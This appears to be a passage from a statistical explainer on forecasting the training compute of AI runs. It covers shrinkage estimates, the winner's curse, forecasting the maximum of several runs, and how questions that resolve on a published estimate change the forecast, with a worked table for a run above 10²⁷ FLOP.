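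With enough models, the prior can be estimated from the estimates themselves. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, describes Smith and Winkler's approach as hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which treats the true values as draws from a common distribution. Subtracting s² from the variance of the estimates gives a quick estimate of τ². If ten estimates have a standard deviation of 0.97 and each has a standard error of 0.61, τ is about 0.75. If their standard deviation is no more than 0.61, error alone could explain the differences, and every estimate should shrink to the average.

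A single τ can shrink a truly exceptional run too much. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) addresses this by giving each case its own random multiplier on the spread, so shrinkage can vary between cases. The effect is similar to that of a prior with thick tails.

Some questions ask for the largest true value among several models, which may not belong to the model with the highest estimate. Suppose five developers each have a run with the constructed posterior, a median of 3.0 × 10²⁶ and an s of 0.50, with independent errors. The largest of the five runs has a median of 1.1 × 10²⁷, nearly four times the median for any single run. A forecaster who answers with the highest of the five posterior medians will give a value that is far too low.

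### Questions settled by an estimate

When a question resolves on a published estimate, the forecaster has to predict that estimate rather than the true value. The question about a 10²⁷ FLOP run before June 2027 might resolve this way. If the estimate's error has standard deviation s_r and is independent of the errors in the forecast, the forecast's variance rises from s² to s² + s_r².

Suppose the expert's figure and the settling figure also have something in common, such as a leaked chip count. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors, and let β = ρ s_r/sₑ be the amount by which the settling error tends to rise for each unit of the expert's error. With m and s for the posterior after the basic update, the forecast for the settling figure has

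mean = (1 − β)m + βmₑ

variance = (1 − β)²s² + (1 − ρ²)s_r²

The shared error pulls the forecast towards the expert's figure, even when that figure is wrong. The next table applies the formula to the question of whether the constructed run will count as more than 10²⁷ FLOP.

| What settles the question | Median (FLOP) | s | Chance above 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.50 | 15% |
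| Independent estimate within a factor of 3 | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.58 | 19% |
| Independent estimate within a factor of 10 | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.79 | 26% |
| Same, ρ = 0.5 | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 0.58 | 24% |
| Same, ρ = 0.9 | 4.8 × 10²⁶ | 0.27 | 12% |
| The expert's own published figure | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 0 | 0% |

In the last row, the forecaster can look up the answer, regardless of how much compute the run actually used. More generally, the best forecast of the figure that settles a question can differ from the forecaster's own estimate of the run's compute, so a good score on such questions is only indirect evidence of skill at estimating compute.

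The formulas assume that the settling figure is a raw measurement, which scatters around the truth. An organisation might instead publish a considered estimate that already includes a prior. Epoch AI's benchmark method partly does this, because it combines benchmark scores with other information about a developer's resources. If the organisation knows everything the forecaster knows and more, its figure will vary less than the truth, and the forecaster should subtract s_r² instead of adding it. For an estimate within a factor of 3, the chance of a figure above 10²⁷ is then about 10% instead of 19%.

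The recorded figure also depends on the settling organisation's definitions. Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute in a separate column from training compute and classifies it partly by how the developer describes the training, so a long reinforcement-learning phase might go in either column. The choice would make little difference for the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, whose final preference-tuning and reinforcement-learning stages took 9% as many chip-hours as the base model. But it would change the recorded figure by a factor of two for a model with as much post-training as pre-training.
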